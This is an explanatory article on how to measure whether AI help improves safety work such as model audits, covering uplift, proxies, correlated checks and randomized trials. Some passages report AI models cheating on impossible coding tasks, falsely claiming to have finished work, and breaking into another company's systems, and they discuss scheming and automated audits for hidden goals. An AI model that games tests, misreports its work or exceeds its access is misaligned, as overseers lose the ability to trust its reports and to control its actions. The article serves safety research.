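# Measuring Whether AI Assistance Improves Safety Work

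## What it means for AI to improve safety work

Safety work is work meant to find, prevent or fix dangerous failures. In artificial intelligence (AI), it includes auditing a model for hidden or unintended behaviour before release, reviewing what a model writes or does, watching AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer) for sabotage, and developing training methods that make a model more honest. In medicine, it includes reading scans for tumours, and in software security, searching a program for holes that an attacker could use. AI systems now help with all of these jobs. They improve the work only if they cause it to be done better, and the figures people usually cite, such as reports filed, tests passed or hours saved, mostly don't measure that effect.

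### Assistants, checkers and autonomous workers

A person who uses an AI assistant is still in charge of the work. For example, an auditor might ask a chatbot to draft test questions or summarise a long log, then decide for herself what to report.

An AI checker examines another system. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on automated auditing, describes two examples. One is a set of agents that look for deception and hidden goals, which researchers used when testing Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 before its release. The other is Petri, a tool in which an auditor model makes up a scenario, simulates the software the target model tries to operate, and talks with the target over many turns to see whether it misbehaves.

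An autonomous worker does all or most of the job. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports on agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 that developed training fixes for ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how such delegation could grow. Each generation of agents would work with human researchers to make the next generation safe, and people would hand over a larger share of the research each time. The end product would be a single estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming (roughly, pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate), and nobody could judge that estimate by counting the experiments behind it.

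### Uplift

Take one piece of safety work, say one reviewer's audit of one flawed model. Let Y be the result: 1 if the audit finds the flaw, 0 if it misses. Write Y(1) for the result with AI help, and Y(0) for the result that the same reviewer would have reached on the same model without it. The effect of the help on this audit is Y(1) − Y(0), which can be +1, 0 or −1. Uplift is the average of that difference over all the audits in question:

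uplift = average of [Y(1) − Y(0)] = average of Y(1) − average of Y(0)

Statisticians call Y(1) and Y(0) potential outcomes because only one of them ever occurs. For an audit done with AI help, Y(0) is the counterfactual, the outcome the audit would have had without that help. Nobody can observe both values for the same case, a difficulty that Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". A pupil who spends a year on a new arithmetic course cannot also spend that year on the old one, and a reviewer who has found a flaw with AI help cannot then search for it without already knowing about it.

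Holland describes two ways around the problem, both of which rest on assumptions that nobody can fully test. Sometimes it is reasonable to assume that a case stays the same from one trial to the next, as when someone flicks a light switch off and on and concludes that it controls the lamp. Human reviewers don't meet this condition because they remember earlier trials. An AI agent restarted with a blank memory comes much closer, so researchers can rerun an agent on the same model as often as their budget allows, while every human attempt requires a new person or a new task.

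A statistical approach estimates the average uplift across audits rather than the uplift in a single audit. Reviewers use AI in some audits and work without it in others, and the difference between the two groups' average results estimates the uplift. This works only if the groups are otherwise comparable, which random assignment achieves on average.

The word "uplift" is slightly unfortunate because it implies improvement, while the average in the equation above can be positive, zero or negative. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 16 people with experience of running such experiments, call it a misnomer because some of the studies find no improvement. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends the neutral "treatment effect" and notes how widely usage varies. The UK's AI safety institute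 has used uplift studies to examine how much AI might help people who intend harm, and OpenAI has used the word for the gain from one model version to the next.

### What an estimand must specify

"Uplift of 20%" means very little unless we know whose work improved, on which tasks and compared with what. A study's estimand is the exact quantity it sets out to estimate. Drug regulators have thought carefully about how to define one. The US Food and Drug Administration's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021) asks trial planners to fix the estimand in advance by naming the treatment and its alternative, the population, the variable they will measure, and the summary that compares the groups. They must also say how they will handle events after treatment starts that change what the measurements mean, such as a patient stopping the drug.

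All of this applies to an audit team. The treatment is access to a particular version of a particular model. The alternative might be no AI, last year's AI, or whatever the staff already use, and the measured effect can differ for each. The population might be veteran auditors or new recruits. The events along the way might include an auditor with access who gives up on the tool after a day, and another without access who quietly asks a chatbot on her phone. A company deciding whether to offer the tool should count both auditors in their assigned groups, because it would also get uneven use if it offered the tool. A researcher who wants to know the tool's effect on those who actually use it has a different estimand and needs further assumptions to estimate it.

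Measured uplift also depends on which tasks are compared. In *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, distinguishes uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in value, and shows that they can differ widely when people change what they work on. Suppose an AI tool lets an audit team write 300 test scripts in the time it used to spend on ten. The time saved is enormous compared with writing all 300 by hand, but small compared with writing only the ten that the team would have written without the tool. The other 290 may be worth a great deal or nothing, depending on whether they find any problems.

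The effect of AI assistance can also change over time. An expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that studies conflate how well people use AI for a task today with how well they would perform some years after a model's launch, once they had become much better at using it. Safety decisions often depend on this later performance, but an experiment run now measures current performance.

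*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that the word "baseline" can mislead. Some researchers use it to mean a control group without AI, while others mean a measurement of the same people before they got AI. The second is much weaker evidence, because staff gain experience and the systems under audit change in the meantime. The paper also suggests testing any claim by checking that it fits into one sentence that names the people and the task, the kind of AI access, the size of the change and its margin of error, the human outcome, the comparison and the period. For example, "AI has doubled our auditors' effectiveness" omits most of these details.

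### Activity, output, proxy and outcome

Choosing what to measure causes the most trouble, because safety teams can measure four kinds of things, and the easiest to measure are the least relevant to whether AI improves safety work.

Activity is what people and machines do: hours worked or saved, code written, experiments run. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR, in a post on the forum LessWrong, asked what this implies about a researcher's total effective output, which is a separate quantity. For example, if coding takes half of a researcher's week and AI makes that half eight times faster, the same work still takes 56% of the original time, a speedup of about 1.8 times.

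Output is what the work produces, such as audit reports, flagged systems, findings and proposed fixes. Output can grow while its quality falls, and a measure of speed will not show it. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a small randomized study in which five people tried to reproduce the computations behind 20 scientific papers. Agents cut the time they needed and helped them past obstacles. But the study had no ground truth for the reproductions, meaning no independently known right answers, so it could not show whether the faster work was also correct. (The five were also co-authors of the paper and knew when they had AI help, which the paper acknowledges as a possible bias.)

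A proxy is something measurable that stands in for the result that matters. The usual example is a model's score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions or tasks. A high score on a flaw-finding benchmark does not establish that auditors who use the model find more flaws, since no auditors took part. Proxies can also stop tracking the result they stand for, especially once people start trying to improve the proxies themselves.

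The goal of safety work is fewer dangerous failures, which is also the hardest result to observe. Serious failures are rare, they may surface long after the audit, and prevented failures leave no record. Nearly every study therefore measures something earlier in the causal chain, and the reader has to judge how strongly that measure is linked to fewer failures.

### A team that reviews 100 systems

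AI can increase a safety team's output without improving its results. In a hypothetical example, a team reviews 100 AI systems, 20 of which have serious flaws. Without AI, the team flags 15 systems, 10 of which are seriously flawed. With AI, it flags 40, but still only 10 are seriously flawed.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Systems flagged | 15 | 40 |
| Flags that are real | 10 | 10 |
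| False alarms | 5 | 30 |
| Flawed systems missed | 10 | 10 |
| Detection rate (real flaws found ÷ all real flaws) | 10/20 = 50% | 10/20 = 50% |
| Precision (real flags ÷ all flags) | 10/15 = 67% | 10/40 = 25% |

AI assistance increased the number of flags from 15 to 40, but the uplift in flaws found is zero. The detection rate, the share of real flaws that the team finds, is unchanged, and precision, the share of reported flaws that are real, has dropped from 67% to 25%. Someone must now investigate 30 false alarms instead of five. Picking 40 systems at random would have caught eight of the flawed ones on average, so the AI-assisted team, which caught 10, is doing only slightly better than chance for the number of flags it raises.

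The systems that the team did not flag also matter, since they are the ones likely to be released. Without AI, 85 systems pass and 10 of them (12%) are flawed. With AI, 60 pass and 10 of them (17%) are flawed. The same number of flawed systems gets through, but passing is now weaker evidence that a system is sound.

A real team sees only part of one column of this table, because it did the work either with AI or without it. The team can work out precision by following up each flag. The detection rate depends on the flaws that nobody found, so measuring it requires someone who knew from the start which systems were flawed. A manager who has neither figure sees only that reports rose from 15 last year to 40 this year, which looks like progress.

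The average effect can also be zero even when AI changes which flaws the team finds. The 10 flaws found with AI may not be the same 10 that the team would have found without it. If the two sets did not overlap, one review with AI and one without would together catch all 20.

### People alone, AI alone, and both together

A company that adopts an AI auditing tool could compare people using it with people working unaided. That comparison would help the company decide whether to give its staff the tool, but to decide whether the staff should still do the job, it would also have to test the AI alone. Suppose that in the 100-system case the AI alone had flagged 30 systems and been right about 14. The tool would then show no uplift for the team, yet the AI alone would find more flaws than the team did with or without it. This would mean that people using the tool were discarding some of its correct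 findings.

This also happens in real experiments. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI across many kinds of tasks. People with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation (0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). In the 171 results from experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (−0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The team's 2024 analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI, found the same pattern (0.64 and −0.23).

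These averages combine experiments with very different results, and the experiments that tested AI alone may not resemble the rest, so neither average can be used to forecast a safety team's results. AI help improved human performance by a wide margin when the AI alone was better than the human alone, but not when the human was better. Expert auditors with a mediocre tool should therefore not expect to gain as much as novices with an excellent one.

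When a person and an AI do better together, what that shows depends on how they share the work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the person mostly oversees the AI, a better result from the pair is evidence that human oversight still improves the work. If they handle separate pieces in parallel, the same result is not evidence about oversight.

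Comparing AI alone with people alone can help decide whether to hand a job over entirely, but the conditions each side works under matter a lot. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, agents produced methods that beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. However, each person had up to eight hours to develop a single idea, while the agents could keep improving theirs against the test scores. This is good evidence that agents can beat an idea a specialist develops in a day, but much weaker evidence that they would beat specialists allowed the same amount of trial and error.

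### Who relies on the answer

Developers rely on safety work when they decide whether to release a model. If an AI-assisted audit finds nothing, they need to know how often such audits miss problems, which they can't learn from a count of past findings.

Regulators increasingly depend on outside audits. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models, and that Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party to audit their compliance each year. These outside reviewers also use AI. When METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, investigated a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, there was so much material that they had to give a substantial part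 of the analysis to AI agents, which the paper notes were often unreliable. A regulator who relies on such a report is also relying on the agents' analysis, including any errors in it.

Funders choose between paying for AI tools and paying for more people, so they need to know the uplift per unit of money, not just the total uplift. They have little evidence to guide that choice. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues observed that it was unclear whether safety teams gain as much from AI as other teams in the same companies, or how often human reviewers miss errors that AI introduces.

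## Why safety work can look better without being better

A safety team that adopts AI can run more experiments and make fewer visible mistakes without its conclusions becoming more accurate. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, which Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute published in May 2026, explains how this could happen even if no agent deliberately sabotages the work.

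### Tasks that people judge badly

The argument borrows a distinction from Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. Crisp tasks, such as checking a mathematical proof, have clear criteria for success and answers that experts agree on. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, but many are still easy to supervise. People can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, for instance, without being able to say how they know. On other fuzzy tasks, human judgement is systematically wrong, and Bowkis and colleagues call these hard to supervise. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, without good evidence, that an aether carried light waves, so polling more of them would not have exposed the mistake.

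Physics recovered because experiments eventually contradicted the theory, but alignment researchers can't count on that. They can't put a possibly dangerous model where it could do serious harm to see what it does, so they study proxies, such as staged tests of honesty or small models trained to misbehave, and then judge how well the results apply to the actual model in real use. If they wrongly conclude that a model is safe, the company releases it, and it may do serious harm before anyone finds the error. The argument depends heavily on harm coming before discovery, and it applies mainly to failures that are both severe and irreversible. Companies do learn from lesser failures after release, such as sycophancy.

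### Errors that survive review

If people train an agent by rewarding research they approve of, training removes only the mistakes they notice.

In a made-up example, an agent's reports contain 100 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 20 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. Reviewers therefore catch 92 errors and miss 28. After training, the agent makes only 10 obvious errors but still makes 20 subtle ones, so reviewers catch 11 and miss 19. The number of errors caught has fallen by 88%, but the number missed has fallen by only 32%, so the work has improved much less than it seems to have. In a worse case, the agent learns to replace obvious errors with subtle ones, and reviewers miss more errors than before.

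Bowkis and colleagues give further reasons to expect AI errors to be harder to catch than human ones. Agents make mistakes that no colleague would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For example, an agent might reveal a test's purpose to the model being tested by naming a file "scheming_test.py". Agents also write far more than people do, which pushes reviewers to skim. Later systems may defend their safety claims with arguments that no human can follow.

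There is little direct evidence for this. The paper cites findings that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time and that GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task in 29% of samples. These figures show that agents produce misleading work, but they include only the cases someone caught. Measuring how much gets past reviewers requires giving them work with known errors and counting how many they miss, as several experiments have done.

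### Checks that share a blind spot

A safety verdict can be wrong even when every study behind it is sound. Ten papers that each offer some evidence that a new model isn't scheming are far more convincing than one if they are independent. But if they all rely on the same theory of how models behave, a mistake in that theory undermines the evidence from all ten.

Simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose a company runs five checks on every model, and each check misses 20% of flaws. If the misses are independent, all five miss the same flaw with probability 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or once in 3,125 cases. Now suppose that a tenth of flaws escape every check, and that each check misses one in nine of the rest. Each check still misses 20% overall, but the probability that all five miss is now

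0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)⁵ ≈ 0.1

or about once in 10, more than 300 times as often. A sixth check with the same blind spot would change almost nothing. The company also can't discover the problem by testing its checks one at a time, because each has a 20% miss rate in both situations. It would have to run all five on the same known flaws and count how often they all fail.

Researchers have measured this kind of dependence among AI judges, which are models that grade other models' answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate: whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or neither. For each of the 1,000 pairs, the correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. A standard formula converts the average correlation r between the errors of k judges into a number of independent judges:

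effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this gives 2.2. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. (By the same formula, the five imaginary checks above have a correlation of 0.44 and are worth 1.8 independent ones.)

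Bowkis and colleagues suspect that AI errors are more correlated than human errors. Kohli's figures are consistent with this. Across three datasets, human panels had 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, while the models had 2.2 to 2.5. But the comparison is biased in humans' favor because the majority human answer was treated as correct, so a mistake that most people shared would count as the right answer.

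Agreement among AI judges from several companies is weaker evidence than the number of judges suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that their ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that errors were even more strongly correlated among the accurate frontier models, including models from different providers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that more accurate models share more of their errors. None of these judges was auditing a model for hidden behaviour, so the exact numbers don't apply to that task. Still, a safety team that treats agreement among several AI reviewers as strong confirmation needs evidence that the reviewers' errors are independent, and the evidence so far suggests they are not.

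### No failures in 300 trials

Some failures are so rare that even perfect checks reveal little about them. Suppose testers run a model through 300 independent, realistic trials and it never misbehaves. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would still have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing all 300. At the usual 95% confidence, then, the testers can rule out only failure rates above about 1%. A model that handled a million tasks a day and failed in 1% of them would fail 10,000 times a day.

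After n trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such trials. AI seems well suited to this work because an auditing agent can write 30,000 scenarios in the time a person needs to write a handful.

However, the rule holds only if the trials are independent, and scenarios written by one agent may closely resemble each other. If the 300 trials are ten versions each of 30 scenarios, and all versions of a scenario come out the same way, the upper limit is about 10%, not 1%. If the grader detects only half of all failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 2% after 300 independent trials with no recorded failures.

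### When a proxy can replace an outcome

Medical researchers have long had to decide when a quick measurement, such as a blood test, may stand in for a slow outcome, such as death. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict condition. A proxy deserves to be called a surrogate only if a test of whether the treatment changes the proxy is also a valid test of whether it changes the true outcome. Write Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and T for the true outcome. The central requirement is then

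P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

Once we know a patient's surrogate measurement, knowing which treatment she received should give us no more information about her outcome. The surrogate has to capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome, and a correlation between the surrogate and the outcome doesn't guarantee that. Molenberghs (2002) noted that Prentice's working criteria are hard to verify and match his definition exactly only for outcomes with two possible values.

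The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the classic case of a proxy that failed. Heart-attack survivors with irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the irregular beats. CAST took patients whose irregular beats had already been suppressed by the drugs and randomly gave them a drug or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide died, against 26 of the 743 taking a placebo. The drugs improved the proxy but more than doubled the death rate, because they also harmed the heart in ways that a count of irregular beats didn't capture.

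An AI writing assistant could violate Prentice's condition in an audit team. When people write reports unaided, the more thorough reports may also be more convincing, so a manager who grades reports on how convincing they are can judge their quality fairly well. If the whole team then starts using an assistant that polishes prose, grades will rise whether or not the audits improve. A proxy that worked before the team used AI needs to be validated again with AI, and perhaps with each new tool.

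### Safety scores that track capability

Nobody in CAST was trying to game the count of irregular beats. When people do optimize for a proxy, it tends to get worse, as Goodhart's law states: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Anyone who tries many training methods and keeps the one with the best score is selecting partly for real quality and partly for anything else that raises the score. AI agents can try far more methods than people can, so the score will stop being informative sooner.

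A safety score can also rise for reasons unrelated to safety work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into one capability score per model, then checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to score lower on the safety benchmark.

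| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike when making decisions | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

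The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so the first three safety benchmarks track capability at least as closely as the capability benchmarks track each other. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety progress. If a company's score on TruthfulQA goes up after its safety team adopts AI, the rise may not be uplift, because the next, more capable model might have brought the same rise with no safety team at all. Comparing methods on a single base model avoids much of this problem. Ren and colleagues also acknowledge that a low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark measures safety.

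Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks for *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) and found that safety benchmarks with the same label often rank models differently. Scores on ethics, bias and privacy benchmarks correlated more strongly with capability than with scores on other benchmarks of the same label, though the correlation between privacy and capability was negative. When scored by accuracy, BBQ, a popular bias test, correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. A benchmark's scoring method was also a better predictor than its subject of which other benchmarks it correlated with, especially when an AI judge did the scoring. Some of these differences may be legitimate, since "safety" covers many properties.

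The formula behind a score can also make poor work look good. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Its headline score combines precision with the share of unsafe records found. A program that answers "unsafe" every time scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested. It would also do very well on a measure that counted only flaws found.

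The same audit shows that a small sample can suggest a pattern that disappears in a larger one. Across seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless records on R-Judge tended to do worse on AgentHarm, a test of whether agents refuse harmful tasks (a correlation of −0.64). Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. Two years on, the original warning holds for some benchmarks, but safety scores don't always just measure capability. The relationship between safety scores and capability depends on the benchmark, the scoring rule and the models, so it needs to be checked each time.

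### The case for optimism

Leike made the best-known case for automating alignment research while he was at OpenAI. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), he argues that checking work is usually much easier than producing it. Football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play, and buyers can compare smartphones they could never build. If the same is true of alignment research, people can have AI do the research and spend their own time checking it.

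His most relevant example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet when two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on acceptance 77% of the time. This is real evidence, but it is weaker than it sounds because the conference accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, so two committees choosing at random would agree about 62% of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that the decisions were right, since reviewers with the same blind spot would make the same mistake about a bad paper.

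Leike's second argument is harder to dismiss. Human research also suffers if people can't recognise good alignment work, because anyone who solved the problem couldn't convince everyone else. AI-assisted work should therefore be compared with fallible human work, and an error rate that looks alarming on its own may still be an improvement.

He also thinks researchers can make progress by improving proxies step by step, replacing each one when it stops being useful. They can start with public benchmarks, which already measure many failures, including deception and sycophancy, as Chen, Wen and Kirchner point out in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

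Leike accepts that pushing too hard on any proxy will produce research that looks compelling but is fundamentally flawed, which is very close to what Bowkis and colleagues fear. He also notes that checking gets much harder if the author is trying to deceive, or if the checker can't safely run the code. He gives dietary supplements as an example of a market where checking fails. Buyers can't test them without a laboratory, and many are bad.

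### Where the two sides differ

Both sides accept that AI can help with testable work and that proxies eventually fail. They disagree about how much of a safety decision depends on work that nobody can test, and about whether success on the testable work will help with the rest.

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) divides research by how people evaluate it. Some work only has to improve a number, such as a model's rate of sycophancy. Some is like normal science, where researchers argue over what an experiment means but can run another one. In the rest, which Carlsmith calls conceptual research, no experiment or proof can settle the question, so people can only think and argue about it. Humans have a good record of evaluating normal science but a poor one in philosophy and futurism. Carlsmith is therefore fairly optimistic about automating experimental alignment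 work but worried about automating conceptual work.

He thinks the first can help with the second. Many automated experiments could test methods for supervising AI and show how far a model's good behaviour on checkable tasks carries over to other tasks. He also expects companies to invest in better evaluation, because unreliable AI research would hold back their products too. But he doesn't assume that people who can judge human research can judge AI research equally well. We usually have good reason to believe that a human colleague is trying to get the right answer, but we may not have good reason to believe this of an AI trained to earn approval.

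A critic in the comments on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* objected that normal science also needs conceptual judgement. The critic's example was two conflicting figures, about 1 and 10 milliseconds, for how fast brain cells reabsorb certain chemical signals. Repeating the experiments would confirm both figures because, on the critic's account, one of the experiments measured something else. Carlsmith replied that people can test that explanation once somebody suggests it. The critic answered that people can check an AI reviewer's claim that a specific idea is missing, but a claim that nothing is missing gives them nothing to check. This is a serious problem for audits, because the decision to release a model often depends on a report that no problems were found.

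In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argues that the most likely route to disaster is "slop", meaning research that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. In his scenario, a company asks its AI how to make a much more powerful system safe, gets a plausible answer, and acts on it. Asking the AI to criticise its own proposal may not help, because it is easier to find arguments that sound good to a particular team than to solve the problem. Proof that the AI wasn't scheming would not help either, since an honest researcher can be mistaken. The post doesn't estimate how often reviewers would fall for such work, so how convincing it is depends on how bad one expects their judgement to be.

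Carlsmith thinks that experiments roughly like today's may be enough to build a trustworthy automated researcher at the level of top human experts, but he concedes that judging whether such a system is safe is partly conceptual. Bowkis and colleagues see that judgement as the main difficulty. Training AI on easier tasks helps only if the skill carries over to hard ones, and nobody can confirm that by grading the hard tasks directly. People can split a hard judgement into parts they can check, but they must then recombine the parts, whose errors may be correlated.

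Experiments could test some of this disagreement. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-experts AI help on questions that experts can already answer, and using the experts' answers as the ground truth. They also propose having one team use an AI to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, also with AI help, tries to find them. Leike's position would look much stronger if assisted reviewers caught nearly all the errors, including kinds they had never seen before, while Wentworth's would look much stronger if the reviewers mostly grew more confident.

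## Randomized trials of people working with and without AI

In a randomized trial, chance decides who works with AI. Auditors who choose to use a new tool may be more skilled, more curious or less busy than those who don't, and any of these differences could change how many flaws they find. Random assignment evens out these differences on average. Researchers have run such trials on programmers, consultants, social scientists and novices in a biology laboratory. None of these trials involved people auditing AI models or doing alignment research, and there may be no published trial that does. Safety teams can still learn from them, because they provide a tested method, a list of ways it goes wrong, and evidence of how badly people judge their own gains.

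### From the coin flip to the result

Researchers can randomize people, tasks or whole teams. If they randomize people, each auditor works either with AI or without it for the whole study. If they randomize tasks, the same auditor uses AI on some audits and not on others, so her own skill affects both sides of the comparison about equally. But a trick she learns from the AI on Monday may help her with an unaided audit on Tuesday, which would make the AI look less useful than it is. Colleagues who share methods can pass on such tricks too, and randomizing whole teams avoids this when the sharing happens within a team. However, a company with 40 auditors in eight teams then has only eight teams to assign, and chance could easily put the best ones in the same group.

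Before collecting data, careful researchers register a plan that fixes the main outcome, the number of participants and the analysis, as Lakhani (2026) did for *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment on AI and teamwork. Otherwise they can measure many things and report the one that looks best. If AI has no effect on any of ten independent outcomes, there is still a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that at least one will appear significant at the usual 5% level. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also asks researchers to report every departure from the plan.

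A grader who knows which reports came from the AI group may mark them up or down. The guidelines recommend removing identifying details from the reports, shuffling them, and giving them to graders who have no other role in the study. This only partly works for audit reports because graders may recognise a chatbot's prose. Planted flaws make grading less subjective because graders can check whether a report names the flaw. Participants always know whether they have AI, and their expectations may affect how hard they work.

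In an intention-to-treat analysis, researchers compare participants by the group they were originally assigned to, even if they ignored the assignment. Auditors who never opened the AI tool still count as part of the AI group, because they may be the busiest or the most sceptical, and removing them from only one group would destroy the balance that random assignment created.

Intention-to-treat analysis usually understates what a tool does for those who use it. Suppose AI raises an auditor's detection rate from 40% to 60%. A quarter of the AI group never uses it, and 15% of the control group uses a chatbot anyway. The AI group will find 55% of flaws and the control group 43%, so a real effect of 20 points shows up as 12. Detecting the smaller difference takes nearly three times as many participants. Researchers can recover the original figure by dividing by the gap in use, which is 75% −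 15% = 60%:

12 points / 0.60 = 20 points

That is the average effect on people whose use of AI depended on their assignment. The calculation is valid only if the assignment affected their results solely through their use of AI. The guidelines recommend reporting it alongside the main comparison, as a check.

*Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a trial in which Anthropic's economists gave 400 social scientists who hadn't yet adopted coding agents two months of access to Claude Code, the company's own product, and followed them and a control group for six months. Those with access started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but hadn't submitted or posted more papers. However, many people in the control group also used AI. For data analysis, 42% of those with access used it, against 35% of the control group, and the gaps for data cleaning (34% and 25%)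 and robustness checks (39% and 28%) weren't much wider. If the gap in use is 10 points, a tool that raises its users' output by half will produce a difference of only about 5% between the groups' averages. Six months is also a short time in which to finish a paper. The trial is therefore weak evidence that coding agents don't lead to more papers.

The same project also shows why randomization matters. Researchers who had already adopted coding agents by choice produced more work than those who hadn't, and an AI grader rated their work higher. That comparison by itself can't show that the agents caused the difference, because people who adopt new tools early may have been more productive to begin with.

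### Slower with AI, and convinced of the opposite

The best-known trial of AI help at work is now mostly of historical interest, because it tested tools from early 2025. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who maintained large open-source projects. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the programmers had worked on them for five years on average. They listed real tasks they wanted to do and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

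METR's developers defined each task before they knew whether they could use AI on it, so neither wordier AI code nor splitting work into smaller pieces could affect the result. Several earlier studies had counted lines of code or submitted changes, which can rise for either reason.

With AI allowed, tasks took 19% longer (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

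A year earlier, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) had found in *How much does AI impact development speed?* that AI made 96 Google engineers about 21% faster, though with a wide margin of error. The two results are compatible because Google's engineers all did the same assigned task using the company's internal tools, while METR's developers worked on code they already knew extremely well. An experienced auditor examining a model family she has studied for years may be more like METR's developers, and a new recruit following a standard protocol may be more like Google's engineers.

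METR looked into 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five, evidence against six, and nothing clear on the other ten. One participant described a possible cause in the LessWrong post *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*. While a prompt was running, the developer would look at social media and stay there long after the answer had arrived. This happened mostly outside the study, and the developer tried to be more conscientious during it. The gap between belief and measurement is an average over 16 people, and this participant's individual interval, from a very large slowdown to a 40% speedup, is too wide to show whether their own impression was wrong.

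The developers in the trial could check a clock, and they were still wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. This is a serious problem for any safety team that evaluates a tool by asking staff whether it helped. An auditor who wants to know whether AI helps her miss fewer flaws has no comparable check, since she doesn't know about the flaws she misses. Her impression is unlikely to be more accurate than the developers' was.

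### A repeat that people didn't want to join

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that AI now appeared to save time. Tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. They took the new developers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, and METR called the data an unreliable signal for reasons mostly unrelated to statistical noise.

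| Problem | Likely effect on the estimated saving |
|---|---|
| More developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI | Too low, if those with most to gain stayed away |
| 30 to 50% of developers held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI | Too low, if AI helps most on those tasks |
| Pay fell from $150 to $50 an hour | Too low, because people had less reason to put up with working unaided |
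| Some developers left no-AI tasks unfinished, and one finished none of them | Too low, if they gave up on the slowest ones |
| Developers did other work while their AI agents ran | Either way: too low if they logged the whole wait, too high if they left out time spent supervising the agent |
| The quality of the finished work differed with and without AI | Either way, depending on which was better |

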